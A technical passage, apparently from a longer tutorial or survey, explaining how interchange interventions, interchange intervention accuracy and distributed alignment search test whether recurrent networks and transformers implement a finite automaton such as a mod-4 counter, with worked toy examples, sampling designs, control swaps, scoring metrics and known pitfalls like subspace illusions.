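In the toy network, copying all four units only reproduced an ordinary run on another string. The same happens in any recurrent network when the tester copies the whole state vector. Let h(w) be the state vector after the network reads the context w. Suppose the base input is a context p followed by a suffix s, and the tester replaces h(p) with h(w) before the network reads s. Each later vector depends only on the previous vector and the next symbol, so from then on the network has the same state vectors, and gives the same output, as in an ordinary run on ws.

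The automaton's prediction is also its ordinary answer on ws, because δ̂(δ̂(q₀, w), s) = δ̂(q₀, ws). The swap therefore succeeds exactly when the network classifies ws correctly, whatever p is. An interchange intervention accuracy of 98% on such swaps means only that the network classifies 98% of the spliced strings correctly. An LSTM's state consists of two vectors, so this argument applies when the tester copies both.

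Any recurrent network that correctly classifies every string as in or out of a regular language satisfies the homomorphism condition on the vectors it reaches, however it works inside. The map τ can send h(w) to the Myhill–Nerode class of w. This is consistent because if h(w) = h(w′), the network gives the same outputs after w and w′ for every suffix. Those outputs are correct, so w and w′ are in the same class. Reading σ takes the vector h(w) to h(wσ) and the class of w to the class of wσ, as the condition requires. Saying that the whole vector implements the minimal automaton therefore adds nothing to saying that the network's outputs are correct. The open questions are which part of the vector holds the state and how simple the encoding is.

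A partial swap can help answer the first question. It combines the part c from one context with the remainder r from another, a combination that may never occur in an ordinary run. The toy network's two pairs are always equal in ordinary runs, but when the tester copies (x, y) from "aaba" into the run on "babb", they become (0, −1) and (0, 1), so the network's outputs on ordinary runs don't determine what it does next.

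This works only if the remainder differs between the two runs. Suppose the toy network accepts when x + u > 1 instead of when x > ½, which doesn't change its ordinary answers. If the tester copies only (x, y) in the same example, then after the network reads the final a, x is 1 and u is −1, so the network rejects and the swap fails. Copying both pairs succeeds, but that replaces the whole state.

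The tester might instead copy only two of the four coordinates, the sums x + u and y + v, and keep the differences x − u and y − v from the base run. This swap succeeds, but both differences are 0 in every ordinary run, so it gives the same result as copying the whole vector and again tests only the network's answer on a spliced string.

### Replacing activations in a transformer

The same argument applies to a transformer if the tester replaces everything that later positions can read from the context. Assume that each position can read only itself and earlier positions. Suppose p and w both have length k, and the tester replaces the activations at positions 1 to k in every layer with those from the run on w. The suffix starts at position k + 1 after either prefix, and everything it reads from the context now comes from w. The suffix positions therefore have the same activations in the first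 layer as in an ordinary run on ws, and the same follows for each later layer up to the output.

The contexts should have equal length because transformers commonly encode the position of each symbol. If w were shorter than p, the suffix would start earlier in an ordinary run on ws than it does after the swap, and the two outputs could differ.

Replacing the activations at only one layer of position k is a stricter test of whether those activations carry the state on their own, because later positions can still read the base context from other activations. If the output still follows the source state across many pairs and suffixes, the network must be getting the state from the replaced activations.

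A transformer might keep no running state and instead have its last position count the a's by looking at every symbol. The tester copies the activations at the fourth position of "aaba" into the run on "babb" and continues with "aa". The fourth symbol is a in the source and b in the base, so in this network the swap has the effect of changing that one symbol. The last position counts four a's instead of three, and the network accepts. The counter would have gone from state 3 to state 1 and rejected. The network would also have rejected without the swap.

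The unrolled automaton is also a poor match for a transformer's layers. Qₜ₊₁ depends on Qₜ in the automaton, but a position in a transformer can use an earlier position's activations only from a lower layer. If an alignment puts all the states in the same layer, overwriting Qₜ cannot change Qₜ₊₁, so the square fails even if the final output is always right. Passing the state from symbol to symbol would require a higher layer for each step, and the network would run out of layers on a long string. A transformer that tracks the state correctly on long strings must therefore compute it another way, and describing that computation requires a different causal model from the step-by-step run.

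## Which pairs of inputs should be swapped, and how is a swap scored?

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average over swaps, so its value depends on which swaps the tester includes. A single swap has a base context p, a source context w, and a suffix x that the network reads after the swap. Let N(p, w, x) be the network's output and A(w, x) the automaton's prediction, which is its ordinary answer on the string wx. For n swaps,

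IIA = (number of swaps with N(p, w, x) = A(w, x)) / n.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) averages over every combination of base and source inputs with equal weight. An automaton usually has infinitely many possible input strings, so the tester has to decide how to sample them.

### Three kinds of pair

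Some pairs have different histories but the same state, such as "abbbbb" and "baaaaa", which both put the mod-4 counter in state 1. Copying the state from one to the other should leave the output unchanged, whatever suffix follows. If the output changes, the copied activations carry information besides the state that the network uses. These pairs can't show that the network uses the state, because a swap at a location the network ignores also leaves the output unchanged.

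In other pairs, the two inputs reach different states that lead to different outputs, so after the swap the network should give the output that the source's state leads to. The earlier swap on "babb", which replaced state 1 with state 3 before the suffix "a", is an example.

In the third kind of pair, the two inputs lead to different states with the same immediate output, such as any two of states 1, 2 and 3 of the counter. The tester then needs a suffix that distinguishes the two states. From each state, exactly one of the four suffixes below leads to acceptance.

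| State | Suffix that leads to acceptance |
|---|---|
| 0 | no suffix |
| 1 | aaa |
| 2 | aa |
| 3 | a |

Replacing base state 1 with source state 2 should change the output for two of these suffixes. For "aa", the output should change from reject to accept. Only state 2 accepts after "aa", so acceptance is evidence for state 2. For "aaa", the output should change from accept to reject, which tests whether the base state has stopped affecting the output.

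A tester needs both suffixes. Suppose the toy network with units x, y, u and v accepts when either x or u is greater than ½. Its answers without patching stay the same, because the two pairs of units are always equal. If the tester copies only (x, y), every predicted change from reject to accept succeeds, because x alone is enough for acceptance. Every predicted change from accept to reject fails, because u still has its old value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) makes the same point about patching in general. Activations are sufficient for a behaviour if copying them restores it, and necessary if replacing them destroys it. They can be sufficient without being necessary, as x and y are for acceptance here.

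### What an ineffective swap scores

Suppose the tester draws the base and source states independently, with all four states equally likely, and scores only accept or reject. After any suffix, the counter accepts from one state in four. If the swap has no effect, the output still follows the base state. It matches the prediction by chance when both states lead to acceptance, with probability 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16, or when both lead to rejection, with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. The IIA is therefore 62.5% at a location unrelated to the state.

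If a swap damages the network so badly that it always rejects, the score is even higher, at 75%, because the automaton predicts rejection from three of the four source states.

To address this, Geiger and colleagues' 2021 study of sentence pairs looked specifically at "impactful" pairs, for which the causal model predicts a different output with the swap than without it. For the counter, these are the other 6/16 of random pairs, and an ineffective swap fails on all of them. An IIA of 90% on random pairs can mean 100% where the prediction stays the same and only 73% where it changes, since 0.625 × 1 + 0.375 × 0.73 is about 0.90.

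But impactful pairs aren't enough by themselves. If half the predicted changes are from accept to reject and half are from reject to accept, a network that always rejects after the swap still scores 50%. With a yes-or-no output, a swap that reverses every answer scores 100%. The tester can catch this by including pairs whose output should stay the same, and should report the score on those pairs separately.

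Geiger and colleagues also kept only examples that the network classified correctly without a swap. This makes failures easier to interpret, since the network wasn't already making a mistake on those examples. But the score then covers only examples the network already gets right, so a tester who does this should report how many examples the filter removed.

### Choosing the contexts

Random strings often reach some states more than others. Of the 16 strings of length 4 over a and b, two put the counter in state 0, four in state 1, six in state 2 and four in state 3. This imbalance almost disappears by length 20 for the counter, but it grows with length if the automaton has a sink state, which no symbol leads out of. For example, if an automaton rejects every string that contains "aa", about 86% of random strings of length 10 end in its sink state, as do about 98% of those of length 20. At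 length 20, both contexts of a random pair are in the sink 97% of the time, so an ineffective swap scores at least 97%.

The tester also has to avoid confusing the state with other properties of the context. If the tester represents the counter's four states by their shortest contexts (the empty string, "a", "aa" and "aaa"), the state always equals the length. A network that stored only the length could then pass the test when the suffixes are made of a's. In a transformer, activations taken from a different position may also carry information about that position.

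The two contexts in a pair should end in the same symbol. If they differ only in the last symbol, as "babb" and "baba" do, the earlier transformer that counts all the a's at the end would pass every test. Copying the fourth position's activations just turns "babb" into "baba", so the output matches the automaton's prediction. If both contexts end in the same symbol, copying that symbol has no effect, and this transformer fails whenever the output should change. It is safer to match several final symbols, since a middle layer may also summarise the last few. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) raises the related possibility that changing different words in a language model's input lets patching trace different information, so the apparent location should vary with the choice of words.

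To balance the design for the counter, the tester could choose the states first and then find strings for them. For each of the 12 ordered pairs of distinct states, the tester could draw 50 pairs of length-12 contexts with matching final symbols and swap the activations at the twelfth position. The tester would then append to each pair of contexts, in turn, the two suffixes that should change the output, each padded to length five with b's at random places. This gives 12 × 50 × 2 = 1,200 swaps, with 600 predicted changes in each direction.

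The output should stay at "reject" with the other two suffixes, which give another 1,200 swaps. A further 800 swaps are between contexts in the same state, using fifty pairs per state and all four suffixes.

### Control swaps

A high score on a balanced design could still have other explanations, and each of the following controls addresses one of them.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
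| Run the base and source contexts with the suffix, without a swap | The network makes mistakes on these strings anyway |
| Copy from a context in a third state | Activations from any other context give the predicted output |
| Insert the average activation over many contexts | Removing the base state is enough |
| Insert a random vector of the same magnitude | Any disturbance of that size is enough |
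| Repeat the whole test on an untrained network | The method finds an apparent state where the network has learned none |

For example, suppose the output changes from reject to accept when state 2 replaces state 1 before "aa". With a source in state 3, the network should still reject. If it accepts, the first result was not specific to state 2.

In the original toy network, which accepts when x is greater than ½, the average of the four values of (x, y) is (0, 0). Inserting this average makes the network reject after every suffix. Inserting a vector of length 1 in a random direction makes it accept one time in three. Both controls score 50% on the 1,200 swaps that should change the output, but they score much higher on changes from accept to reject (100% and 67%) than on changes from reject to accept (0% and 33%). Successful changes to "reject" are therefore weak evidence when the network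 usually rejects.

Random vectors are more useful as a comparison than for locating the state. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* warns that Gaussian noise can put a network in conditions that never occurred in training and produce unreliable results. Copied activations come from a real run, but combining them with the base run's other activations can also create unusual conditions.

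Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran the untrained control on a task with four objects, where the correct output is "true" if the first two objects match and the last two match, or if neither pair does. They used training to search for the best location. In a trained network, the search found locations with an IIA of 100% in the first layer, while scores in the third layer were close to the chance level of 50%. The search couldn't raise the IIA above chance in small untrained networks, but it did in untrained networks whose hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. An untrained control should therefore have the same size as the trained network and go through the same search.

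### Scoring a swap

The simplest score checks whether the network's top output is the predicted one. This matches the definition of acceptance but hides the size of the effect. A swap that raises the probability of "accept" from 0.02 to 0.49 counts as a complete failure, while one that raises it from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a success. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends using several scores, including at least one continuous one.

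A change in probability is continuous, but it exaggerates effects near the threshold. Networks usually compute a raw score for each output, called a logit, and convert the logits to probabilities. With two outputs, if d is the logit of "accept" minus the logit of "reject", then

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ).

A swap that raises d from −6 to −2 raises this probability by only 0.12, while an equal increase in d from −2 to 2 raises it by 0.76. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* generally recommends the difference between logits instead of probability, because probability can also miss components that push against the correct answer.

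Testers can express that difference as a share of the expected change:

recovery = (d after the swap − d for the base) / (d for the source − d for the base).

Here the base and source values come from ordinary runs with the same suffix. A value of 0 means the swap had no effect, and 1 means it moved the output all the way to the source's. The ratio is unstable when the two ordinary runs give similar outputs, so it suits only pairs for which the output should change. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) limits a ratio of this kind to between 0 and 1. This allows simple error bounds, but it turns every negative effect into 0, so a location whose effects are random and average to 0 can get a mean score above 0.

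The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole output distributions. It is the sum over outputs y of P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)), where P is the reference distribution and Q is the network's distribution after the swap, and it is 0 only if the two are equal. A natural reference is the network's ordinary output distribution after the source context and the same suffix. If that distribution gives "accept" a probability of 0.95 and the swapped run gives it 0.70, the top output is right, but the divergence is 0.20 with natural logarithms.

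KL divergence is most useful for networks that predict the next symbol, because it reflects changes in the probability of every symbol, not just the most likely one. But it also counts differences unrelated to the automaton's state, such as a slight preference for b after long contexts. The tester can estimate roughly how much divergence these differences cause by comparing ordinary runs on different contexts that lead to the same state.

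The choice of score matters most when swaps are disruptive. Asiaee compared networks with simplified versions of them by swapping each unit in a chosen set with some probability. When this probability was at most 0.2, the scores based on top output, KL divergence and squared distance were statistically indistinguishable, all between 0.94 and 0.99. At 0.5, the top-output score was 0.67 and the KL score was 0.58, and their error bounds no longer overlapped. Both scores can be correct because they measure different things, so a threshold such as "90% faithful" is only meaningful if the tester specifies the score.

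### How precise is the average?

Asiaee treats IIA as an estimate of an average over a stated distribution of inputs and swaps. If the tester fixes the number n of independent swaps in advance, then with 95% probability the estimate is within

√(log 40 / 2n)

of the true value. This is Hoeffding's inequality, and it gives 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 swaps. A margin of one point takes about 18,400 swaps. Independence matters here. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues formed a million ordered pairs from 1,000 examples, and since each example appears in 1,999 of them, those pairs carry much less information than a million independent ones.

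The bound also fails if the tester keeps checking the result and stops when it looks good. To allow for this, Asiaee uses *confidence sequences*, which are series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value with the stated probability. The simplest version spreads the permitted 5% chance of error over all possible stopping points, which widens the margin at 1,000 swaps to 9.5 points.

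A more efficient version uses an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value m of the true average, starting with one unit of money. If m is correct, the bets are fair, so the probability that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The interval excludes every m for which the money has reached 20 units. This works especially well when nearly all swaps give the same result. In one test, the "simplified" network was identical to the original, so every swap agreed. Establishing a score of at least 90% took 889 runs with the simple method and 64 with betting.

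Asiaee's method also lets the tester concentrate on likely failures. Suppose the tester wants an equally weighted average over the counter's 12 ordered pairs, but swaps from state 3 into state 0 have started to fail. The tester could devote 30% of the draws to that pair and spread the other 70% equally over all 12. That pair then comes up with probability 0.358 instead of 1/12, so an unweighted average would overstate the failures. To correct for this, the tester weights that pair's results by 0.23 and all others by 1.43.

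Asiaee tested these methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy. In 500 runs that checked the interval after every ten swaps and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value, the 95% betting intervals contained the true value 96.6% of the time. Plain random sampling needed fewer swaps than two adaptive methods that concentrate on failures. The median was 1,217 swaps, against 1,708 and 3,800, to confirm a high score, and 88, against 201 and 118, to show that a score was low. The second comparison is close given only five runs per method, but adaptive sampling had no clear advantage.

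The same experiments show how much the score depends on the swaps. One simplified network kept 256 of the 512 units in a layer. It scored 0.99 when each of those units had a 10% chance of being swapped and 0.69 when the chance was 50%. Error bounds make each figure more reliable, but they can't show which swaps are relevant to the claim or whether the hypothesis behind the swaps is right.

### Testing the metrics on known explanations

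In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether such scores distinguish correct hypotheses from incorrect ones. They built ten simulated systems with known explanations, including logic circuits, a predator–prey model and a transformer compiled from a sorting program. They then deliberately broke the explanations and compared how well more than thirty metrics separated the valid explanations from the broken ones. Metrics based on causal abstraction performed best.

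They also designed six subtle failures, and IIA detected only two. One was an explanation that gave a causal role to a variable with no effect on the output, like the units u and v in the toy network. In two of the failures IIA missed, the output could depend on variables the explanation left out. Méloux and colleagues therefore propose the *causal abstraction error*, which also disturbs the unassigned variables and counts any change as an error. It detected all six failures, but like Beckers and Halpern's condition on unassigned activations, it can be too strict for a neural network.

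One of the errors that IIA missed is harmless for an automaton. The explanation gave an intermediate value as 3x instead of 2x, and its next step compensated, which amounts to renaming the states. In another missed case, the explanation wrongly gave an intermediate variable no effect on the output. Swaps as defined here should expose that error, because copying the variable changes the system's output but not the explanation's. Conversely, Méloux and colleagues report that IIA detected a disagreement about a value that no ordinary input produces, which copying from real runs should not reach. Their implementation of IIA probably differs from the one described here, so its score of two out of six may not carry over.

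For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to detect a broken explanation, but the number needed depends on how often the explanation is wrong. For the compiled transformer, Méloux and colleagues used an explanation that failed only when the first item in the list was the smallest, and the number of tests they needed grew in proportion to the length of the list. The size of the transformer made no difference. In general, if a fraction p of swaps fail, a tester needs about 3/p random swaps for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or about 3,000 if one swap in a thousand fails. If a network mishandles just one of the counter's 12 ordered pairs of states, a tester who picks pairs at random needs 35 swaps for the same chance, whereas the balanced design always includes that pair.

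## How freely may one search for the place where the state is stored?

A swap test must be applied at a specific location, and testers rarely know in advance where a trained network stores the automaton's state. They can search for it, but the more freely they search, the more likely they are to find a location that passes the test for the wrong reason.

### Why single units rarely hold the state

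The toy network was built to store the state in the units x and y, but training doesn't particularly favor this arrangement. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) also points out that an activation vector in a transformer probably carries more variables than it has dimensions, so each variable can't have its own unit.

Geiger and colleagues show how this can mislead a tester, using a network with two hidden units. It takes inputs i and j, each 0 or 1, and should return "true" only if both are 1. It computes

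h₁ = i cos 20° − j sin 20° and h₂ = i sin 20° + j cos 20°,

and returns "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. Suppose the tester assumes that h₁ holds i. On the input (0, 1), h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94. Copying h₁ = 0.60 from the run on (1, 1) raises the sum to only 1.54, so the network still returns "false", although changing i to 1 should give "true". The network does keep i and j apart, but it spreads each over both units. Rotating the pair (h₁, h₂) back by 20° gives i and j as the new coordinates, and swapping the first of these gives "true".

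### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by training. For an automaton, it works like this:

1. Choose a layer and position, and the number k of dimensions that the state may occupy. Start with a random rotation matrix R.
2. Run the network on a base context p and a source context w, and save the activation vectors h_b and h_s.
3. Multiply both vectors by R.
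4. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base vector with those of the rotated source vector.
5. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run, and let the network read a suffix x.
6. Adjust R to make the automaton's predicted output, A(w, x), more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.

If D is the diagonal matrix with k ones followed by zeros, and I is the identity matrix, steps 3 to 5 give the network the vector

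h* = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_b + D R h_s].

Over n swaps, the training minimises

L(R) = −(1/n) Σ log P(A(w, x) | h*, x),

where P is the network's output probability after the swap. The tester then measures the IIA on new swaps. A later variant, Boundless DAS, also learns k.

On Geiger and colleagues' task with four objects, a search that learned a rotation reached 100%, while a search through groups of neurons reached only 60%. The neuron-based alignment closest to the learned rotation scored 73%. These figures come from the swaps used for fitting.

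A perfect score doesn't establish what the subspace contains. In a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, Geiger and colleagues found a subspace that seemed to hold whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car". They then trained a second rotation inside this subspace and could swap the identity of a single word with an IIA of 97–98%, so the subspace held the two words rather than the relation between them. The same check on the four-object network scored about 50%, which is chance, so that network did store whether the objects matched. Similarly, a subspace that appears to hold an automaton's state might instead hold the last few symbols, from which later layers compute the state.

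### Maps that do the work themselves

A rotation can find a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, so a tester could replace R with any invertible function φ. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test then becomes empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

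- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of finite strings is.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has a unit for each of the algorithm's variables, in an order that fits the algorithm's steps, and at least one spare unit in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

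Under these assumptions, for every algorithm that solves the task, there is a φ with which the algorithm passes every interchange intervention on the network. Since the activations identify the input, φ can compute any variable of the algorithm and place it in one coordinate. After a swap, the inverse of φ can pick activations that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost surely holds for untrained transformers, if one ignores rounding. But the theorem proves only that φ exists, so they also tested whether training can find it, using reversible neural networks as flexible maps. On the four-object task, rotations again scored much worse in the third layer than in the first. The flexible maps scored nearly 100% in all three layers, so the variable's apparent location depended on the map. The most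 flexible map scored over 80% even on untrained networks.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to name the recipient of a gift. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was the first or second person named. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. The flexible maps aligned the algorithm with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect when the models were untrained. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored close to 100% both before and throughout training. Rotations came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model.

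However, the flexible maps' IIA stayed near 50% on an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps' limited capacity. Their *non-linear representation dilemma* is that linear maps may miss real variables, but without the restriction to linear maps there is no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

### A map that runs the automaton

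This problem is especially likely to arise with automata. The state is a function of the context, and the activations usually identify the context, so a strong enough map can run the transition function itself. No published source seems to give this construction for automata, but it is simple.

Suppose a recurrent network solves the mod-4 counter's task by storing the whole string and counting the a's only when it has to answer. For each state of the counter, list the contexts that lead to it, with shorter ones first and those of equal length in alphabetical order:

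| State | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (empty) | b | bb | bbb | … |
| 1 | a | ab | ba | abb | … |
| 2 | aa | aab | aba | baa | … |
| 3 | aaa | aaab | aaba | abaa | … |

Let φ map the activations after each context to two coordinates, the context's row and its column. If the base context is "ba" and the source context is "aaa", replacing the base's row coordinate with the source's gives the row for state 3 and the third column. The inverse of φ maps this pair to the network's activations after "aaba". When the network then reads the suffix "a", it continues as it would on "aabaa" and correctly accepts.

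This works for every pair of contexts and every suffix, so the IIA is 100%. The network therefore passes the test for a separate state variable, although it stores only the string and φ does the counting. Every swap also produces activations from an ordinary run, so they don't look unusual.

The construction needs a network that already answers correctly. A network that hasn't learned the task may have no activations that give the right answer after every suffix, and φ can't choose activations based on a suffix the network hasn't read yet. In the Pythia experiments, each swap had to produce only one answer. Testing several suffixes after each swap therefore makes it harder to align an automaton with a network that can't do the task, but it doesn't detect the network that stores the string.

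### Activations that never occur in an ordinary run

Rotations can also mislead, because a partial swap may create activations that the network never produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that this is almost unavoidable. Suppose a network's ordinary activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. With enough swaps, the same happens for nearly every shape except a box with sides parallel to the axes.

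Such *divergent representations* are harmless to most claims if the rest of the network doesn't respond to the difference, but they are a problem if they activate a *hidden pathway*, a part of the network with no effect in ordinary runs. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described such a case, now known as a subspace illusion. It combines a direction that carries information the network doesn't use with a dormant direction that could affect the output but never varies in ordinary runs.

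We can make the toy network show the illusion. We add a third pair of units, (z, w), which starts at (0, 0) and makes the same quarter turns as the others, so it stays at (0, 0) in every ordinary run. The network now accepts when x + 2z is greater than ½, which leaves its ordinary answers unchanged. We then choose a rotation whose first two coordinates are (u + z)/√2 and (v + w)/√2, and swap these. After the swap, (z, w) is half the difference between the source's (u, v) and the base's.

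For the base context "babb" and the source context "aaba", this makes (z, w) equal to (0, −1). When the network reads the suffix "a", x becomes −1 and z becomes 1, so x + 2z is 1 and the network accepts, as the counter predicts. x + 2z always equals the value that x would have had after the source context and the same suffix. The IIA is therefore 100% for every pair and suffix, although the network uses neither (u, v) nor (z, w) in ordinary runs.

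Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that a swap can change directions that later layers ignore without being misleading, because a genuine variable may lie at an angle to those directions. This is a fair point, but the swap in the toy network is still misleading because its whole effect comes from a dormant pair.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to measure how readily a search would exploit them. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt. In a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of distributed alignment search's successes depended mostly on the planted pathways, except when the pathways kept every unit within its normal range. In a task about singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from under 10% in GPT-2 to as much as 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. These figures show how often a search uses a convenient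 pathway when one exists, not how common such pathways are.

A search can go wrong even without a dormant direction. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a map to make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb is singular or plural, which should not be possible in a competent model of English. The map was linear, a rotation and an adjustment to two coordinates, and it succeeded by linking a direction that separates "man" from "woman" to a direction that changes the verb. A similar map found a "carry" variable for two-digit addition in Llama 3.1 8B, but deleting the two dimensions it used reduced accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%.

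For an automaton, using several suffixes offers some protection here too, because a direction that merely pushes the network towards "accept" can produce the right output for only one of the counter's four test suffixes. Using several suffixes doesn't protect against the dormant pair in the toy network, which follows the counter's transitions exactly.

### How well the safeguards work

Muratore and Mathis use only linear maps because of the 2025 theorem. This rules out the row-and-column map unless the network lays out its activations that way, but it may also miss a real state that the network encodes non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear codes but reports no known case in a pretrained large language model. The restriction is therefore riskiest for small recurrent networks. It also doesn't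 prevent every illusion, since the one in the toy network needs only a rotation, which is linear.

Testing an untrained network reveals the problem with the flexible maps in the Pythia experiments, as long as the test uses the same kind of map. But it doesn't reveal the problem with the row-and-column map, which fails on an untrained network because that network gives wrong answers. A more informative comparison is a network that solves the task by a different known method, such as one built to store the string.

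New contexts alone are a weak test of a fitted map, and holding out states or transitions makes the test stronger. In the 2025 experiments, flexible maps generalised to new test examples, but their interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low when the test sentences used names absent from the fitting data. For the counter, a tester could fit the map on nine of the 12 ordered pairs of distinct states, with each state still appearing as both base and source, and test it on the other three.

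Holding out a whole state is stricter, but the result depends on how the network encodes the states. In the original toy network, the codes for states 0, 1 and 2 already span the plane of x and y, so a rotation fitted to them also works for state 3. If the network had a separate unit for each state, fitting to states 0, 1 and 2 would not lead the search to include the fourth unit. The fitted rotation would then fail on state 3 even though the network implements the counter.

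Holding out a transition needs similar care. To hold out the step from state 2 to state 3, the tester has to exclude every swap after which the counter takes that step. But every suffix that separates state 1 from state 2 has at least two a's, so it takes the counter through this step from either state. The remaining swaps would then not require the search to distinguish the two states. A tester can avoid this by holding out the step only for certain base states.

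These tests detect a map that has memorised its examples, but not one that has learned to count a's, because the counting rule is as general as the automaton's.

Distance from ordinary activations is a poor guide to whether a swap succeeded genuinely. In Liu and Chen's he-or-she task, the swaps that succeeded through planted pathways were typically closer to ordinary activations than those that succeeded genuinely. Liu and Chen instead force later units back into their normal ranges and measure how much of the effect disappears. This identified most of the planted pathways, but was unreliable when each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

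In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard swaps depended on units outside their normal range. When Liu and Chen excluded the most obvious directions from the search in Qwen2.5-7B, the figure rose to about 30% on the verb task. These results provide little evidence about unusual combinations, because the same check detected at most 2.6% of those in the models with planted pathways.

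Another option is to discourage unusual activations during the search. Grant and colleagues pull each swapped vector towards the average of ordinary vectors with the intended values. For the counter, this could be the average over real contexts in state 3. In a small artificial task, the method cut a measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 while IIA stayed above 99%. Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in later layers. In GPT-2, this reduced the share of he-or-she successes that relied on the more visible planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%. But when they barred the search from the genuine location, at least 92% of the remaining successes still used those pathways.

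Copying the whole vector at one layer and position avoids the search. In a recurrent network this only reproduces an ordinary run, but in a transformer it is a useful first test. It can fail because it also copies everything else the vector holds. Still, if copying the whole vector doesn't change the output but copying a fitted part of it does, the tester should find out why before concluding that the part holds the state.

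## How is a partial or approximate implementation measured?

Trained networks rarely satisfy causal abstraction exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) replaced the yes-or-no condition with a distance between the simple model's predictions and the detailed model's behavior.

### The worst case and the average

The tester first chooses a distance d between results in the simple model. For the mod-4 counter, d could be 1 for any two different states, or it could be the number of steps between them around the cycle. For each input b and intervention i, the two routes around the commuting square give two results. The automaton is an α-approximate abstraction of the network if these are never more than α apart:

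max over b and i of d(τ(network's run on b under i), automaton's run on b under ω(i)) ≤ α.

With α = 0, this is exact abstraction. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of d open because researchers care about different errors.

The worst-case distance isn't very informative when each swap either succeeds or fails, because one failure in a million swaps gives a distance of 1, the same as failing every time. Sampling also can't establish that the worst-case distance is low, because an untested swap might fail.

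Beckers and colleagues also define two looser versions. One averages the distance over inputs but still takes the worst intervention. The other also averages over the different ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention. In their example, a room could be set to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will almost never do this, so that case should get little weight. In the counter, different source contexts leave slightly different vectors for state 3, and copying any of them counts as setting the state to 3. The tester would average over these vectors and over base inputs, then report the distance for the worst source state. If swaps always succeed for source states 0, 1 and 2 but only 60% of the time for state 3, the distance is 0.4.

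Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) averages over the source states as well, so here it is 90%. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) treats IIA as one case of a general scheme in which the tester chooses a similarity measure, a distribution over interventions and a way to combine the scores. For IIA, the similarity measure is whether the outputs match, the distribution is the one the swaps are sampled from, and the scores are combined by taking their mean.

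Méloux and colleagues also use the mean in their causal abstraction error, because it is easier to estimate than the worst case. Asiaee recommends reporting such means for both mild and severe swaps. Even then, very different networks can have the same intermediate score.

### Two networks that score 50%

Suppose a tester scores the exact state of the mod-4 counter. After each swap, the tester tries no suffix, "a", "aa" and "aaa". From any state, the counter accepts after exactly one of these four, so the one it accepts identifies the state. A swap succeeds if that state matches the source's. If all states are equally common, swaps with no effect score 25%.

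The *parity network* stores only whether the number of a's is odd or even. After a swap, it behaves as if it were in a randomly chosen one of the two states with the source's parity, so it scores 50%.

The *partial counter* runs the counter exactly, but only on 71% of contexts. A swap succeeds only if both contexts are among these, so the score is 0.71 × 0.71, which is also about 50%.

A table of success rates by source and base state can distinguish the two networks. Suppose the partial counter works on every context in states 0 and 1, on 84% of those in state 2 and on none in state 3, which makes 71% overall. Its table is then:

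| Source state | Base 0 | Base 1 | Base 2 | Base 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| 2 | 84% | 84% | 71% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The parity network has 50% in all 16 cells. But so does the partial counter if the contexts it handles are spread evenly over the four states. In that case, the tester can tabulate which state the network reaches after each swap. For the parity network, this gives:

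| Source state | Reaches 0 | Reaches 1 | Reaches 2 | Reaches 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |

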